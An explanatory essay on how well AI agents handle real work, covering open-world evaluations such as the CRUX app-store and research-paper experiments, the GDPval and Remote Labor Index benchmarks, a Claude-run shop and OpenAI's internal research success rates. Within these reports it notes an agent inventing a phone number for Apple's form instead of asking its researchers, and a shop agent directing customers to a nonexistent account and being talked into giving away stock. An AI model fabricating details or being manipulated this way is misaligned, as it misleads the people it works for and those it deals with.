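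Together, the results support the view that models improve fastest on tasks that a program can check, though the tasks also differed in many other ways. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who had welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tasks, said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. He also said researchers had much more work to do.

Another way to test the chart is to compare it with ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart greatly overstates the length of task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. By METR's usual curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 90% of tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of that length in October. Some gap is to be expected, because METR bases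 the length of its self-contained tasks on how long they take people who are new to them, while OpenAI's researchers already know their projects.

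## Testing agents on real work, 2023–2026

Researchers who build a benchmark have to state each task exactly and find an easy way to score it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that these requirements lead scores both to overstate and to understate what models can do. A task defined precisely enough to test a model can also be used to train one. Developers increasingly train models on automatically scored tasks that closely resemble benchmark questions, and one leading testing platform, Harbor, is also a training platform. A model can therefore do well on questions it has never seen without being equally good at the work they are supposed to represent.

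In SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, models try to repair real faults in open-source software, and a repair is accepted if the program then passes a set of tests. METR later had maintainers of such software review repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Because both checks were applied to the same repairs, this is fairly direct evidence that automatic scores can overstate a model's ability.

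Scores can also be too low. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because the researchers can afford only a small budget for each of several hundred tasks. No benchmark could include hundreds of projects on the scale of one that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran in 2026. He spent about $20,000 having a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. After two weeks it could compile the core of the Linux operating system and the game Doom. It was less efficient than a standard compiler with optimisations turned off, though, and once it reached about 100,000 lines, repairing one part tended to break another.

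Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and closely examine what it does.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | An isolated test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many connected steps |
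| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human help | Only to set up the test | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested |
| Judging | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation doesn't need all five features. The compiler project ran in isolation, and so did an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game and got stuck in one cave for about 80 hours.

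This approach has serious weaknesses. With only one or two attempts, luck can easily outweigh the difference between two models, and a single success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it would succeed. Other researchers can't repeat a test exactly on a live website that keeps changing. Experts have to judge the results, and they may miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help also makes it hard to tell how much the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because they want early warning of what agents can do at their best. They recommend publishing the logs, the costs and a record of every human intervention.

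### An app for ten days and $1,000

The team started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. Kapoor and colleagues were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw and had its own email and developer accounts.

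The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple's computers block software from approving certain security prompts, the researchers had kept the final release decision for themselves, and the harness crashed once. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent forgot where to find login details it already had. After a researcher prompted it to look again, it found a stored key and continued.

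The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25, and the other 97.5% went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers were partly responsible for the bill because they had told the agent to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

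The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, although it did ask them for help with the login. They had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing and a promotional picture had obvious formatting errors. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success.

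Apple raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Setting up the computer and accounts took only about eight hours and would not need repeating for each app, so one person could soon submit large numbers of apps. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

### Research questions without an answer key

The difficult part of the second CRUX experiment was deciding what would count as a good answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personalities language models adopt, and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The team gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude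 Opus 4.8 and access to powerful computers for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They also began with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

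The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the experiment never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, although they needed to rethink their experiments. The reviewer's overlap with the experts might suggest that models could learn research from AI reviewers, but both papers were poor, so it is unknown whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

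Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their co-authors for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen.

The reviewers in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The sample was also tiny, although an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness made similar mistakes on one of the questions. Newer models may do better. The research team acknowledges that it is known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and says it included researchers with other views for that reason.

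The essay also explains why a few remaining weaknesses could matter a great deal. If agents could do 80% of a research project 100 times as fast, while people did the other 20% at the usual speed, the project would take 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, making it less than five times as fast.

### Two tests of paid work

CRUX is too small to show how agents perform across the economy. In 2025 researchers released two larger tests based on paid work, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

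*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For each task, another expert compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues' conference slides on *GDPval* report a top score of about 74% by 2026.

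The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In the first results, the agent Manus had the most work accepted, at 2.5% of projects, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.

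| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 |
| Typical results | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | 3D models, videos, designs, web apps |
| Average time for a professional | about 7 hours | at least 25 hours |
| Judges | Experts who don't know which work is the model's | People who compare the work with a paid professional's |
| Best score at launch | just under 50% | 2.5% |
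| Best reported score in 2026 | about 74% | about 16% |

One reason for the difference is how much of the job someone has already done for the model. In one GDPval task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write instructions for managing reservations. The model receives one document listing the steps and another with the screenshots, so it mainly has to organise and present them. In a Remote Labor Index project, the client supplies a recorded voiceover and asks for a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent has to decide what to show at every moment and then animate it.

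The two tests also set different standards for acceptable work. A GDPval judge chooses the better of two pieces of work, so a model can win even if its version still needs editing, whereas a freelance client needs a finished product. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Claude Fable 5's drawing of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the judges still considered the design unprofessional.

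The type of work probably explains agents' failures on the Remote Labor Index more than its length does, because many of the projects require professional design or editing programs and agents are still bad at operating software through a screen. The projects take more than three times as long on average, but agents did no worse on the longer ones. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing the music in a recording or trying out a fast-moving game, yet finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating time horizons for this test.

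Some of the improvement since 2025 came from giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises its work. The three newest models all had this help, but their scores ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 15.8% for Fable 5, so the choice of model matters too. Fable 5 also had a higher spending limit, $150 per project instead of the usual $50. If every project reached that limit, each acceptable result would cost 150/0.158, or about $950, compared with an average freelancer's fee of about $600. The true cost is lower because many projects stay under the limit, but someone also has to work out which results are acceptable.

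The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that judgement. It adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. It ranked models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated how much of their work was good enough. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, it would have had to open and inspect the 3D model, which requires skills that the agents lack. Some of the newest GDPval rankings also rely solely on an automatic judge. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026 with a score of 1890, which isn't a percentage and can't be compared with the experts' 74%.

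Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Models don't have to find out what a client wants, negotiate a deadline or deal with a change of plan. A rise in GDPval scores is good evidence that models can take over more pieces of office work, but it doesn't show that they can replace the person who decides which pieces are needed.

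### A shop run by Claude

A business has to deal with customers as well as produce good work. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small office shop with real stock, customers and money. Success was easy to measure from the shop's profit or loss, but nobody could list beforehand what customers might ask for.

In the first phase the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In the second phase, according to Kapoor and colleagues, the agent corrected its earlier failures and made a weekly profit. But people could still talk it into giving away stock. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that a vending machine run by Claude went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

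A profitable week is weak evidence that an agent can run a shop unsupervised. If a shop earns $50 a week in 19 weeks out of 20 but loses $1,500 in the other by giving away stock, it loses an average of $27.50 a week. Customers who discover how to manipulate the agent can also do it again, much as Go players repeatedly exploited KataGo. Andon Labs has since begun a longer trial by giving an AI agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and telling it to make a profit.

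### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have many real tasks in their own research departments. OpenAI published its first report on this work in September 2026 and an update on 18 November. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often its agents complete it on their own.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
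| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives rates for broader categories between August and October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

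Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the two companies' data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

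Naam then compared these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he could estimate a newer model's horizon from its index score. The benchmark estimates were 33 times the 16 minutes he had calculated from real work for OpenAI and 41 times the nine minutes for Google. That puts the benchmark horizons at about nine hours and six hours.

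OpenAI's published rates are consistent with his figure of 16 minutes. If the two October rates apply to tasks near the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of METR's usual shape through them reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes. But 16 minutes is far from either point, so small errors would change the estimate a lot. If the success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimate would have been 24 minutes.

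The same curve reaches 50% at about two hours and 13 minutes, much closer to the measured points. The March curve reaches 50% at 51 minutes and 80% at 13 minutes. By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than recent benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's evidence of a growing gap between benchmarks and real work comes from the 80% level. At 50%, the gap seems to be growing much more slowly, if at all.

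### Is the comparison fair?

The ratios of 33 and 41 partly reflect METR's choice to time people who are new to a task. In its own test, such people took five to 18 times as long as regular staff. A similar difference at the AI companies would reduce the gap to between about two and eight times. Naam acknowledges that people expected some difference of this kind, perhaps as much as tenfold, but his ratios are larger. So timing newcomers probably accounts for much of the gap, but not all.

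The tasks also differ, because a benchmark designer checks that each one is clear and possible, while a busy researcher may give an agent a vague request or one that nobody could complete. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for this in OpenAI's figures, and says the size of the correction doesn't affect his main conclusions. Part of the gap may also come from the messiness of real projects, which is Naam's point. Failing because a request is unclear still counts as a failure, since a good colleague could often clear it up by asking a question.

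Success rates are also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. If they give better models harder work, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. If they learn to avoid the jobs agents do badly, success rates will rise even if the models stay the same. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain part of the improvement it reported, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

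Results also depend on what counts as success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the September report counted some tasks as successful even though a person had stepped in. People stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November figures cover work that agents completed on their own. This better measures how far a company could do without people, but it treats a task that needed one short correction as a failure, even if the agent saved someone most of a day.

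For these reasons, the ratios are a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate. They do show that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean agents will reliably complete real research tasks of that length. Both companies' data support this, and the companies have little reason to make their own products look worse.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. In October the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with both an experienced human engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited all of its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, some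 said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea had been his own but had worked well only after the agent suggested a change.
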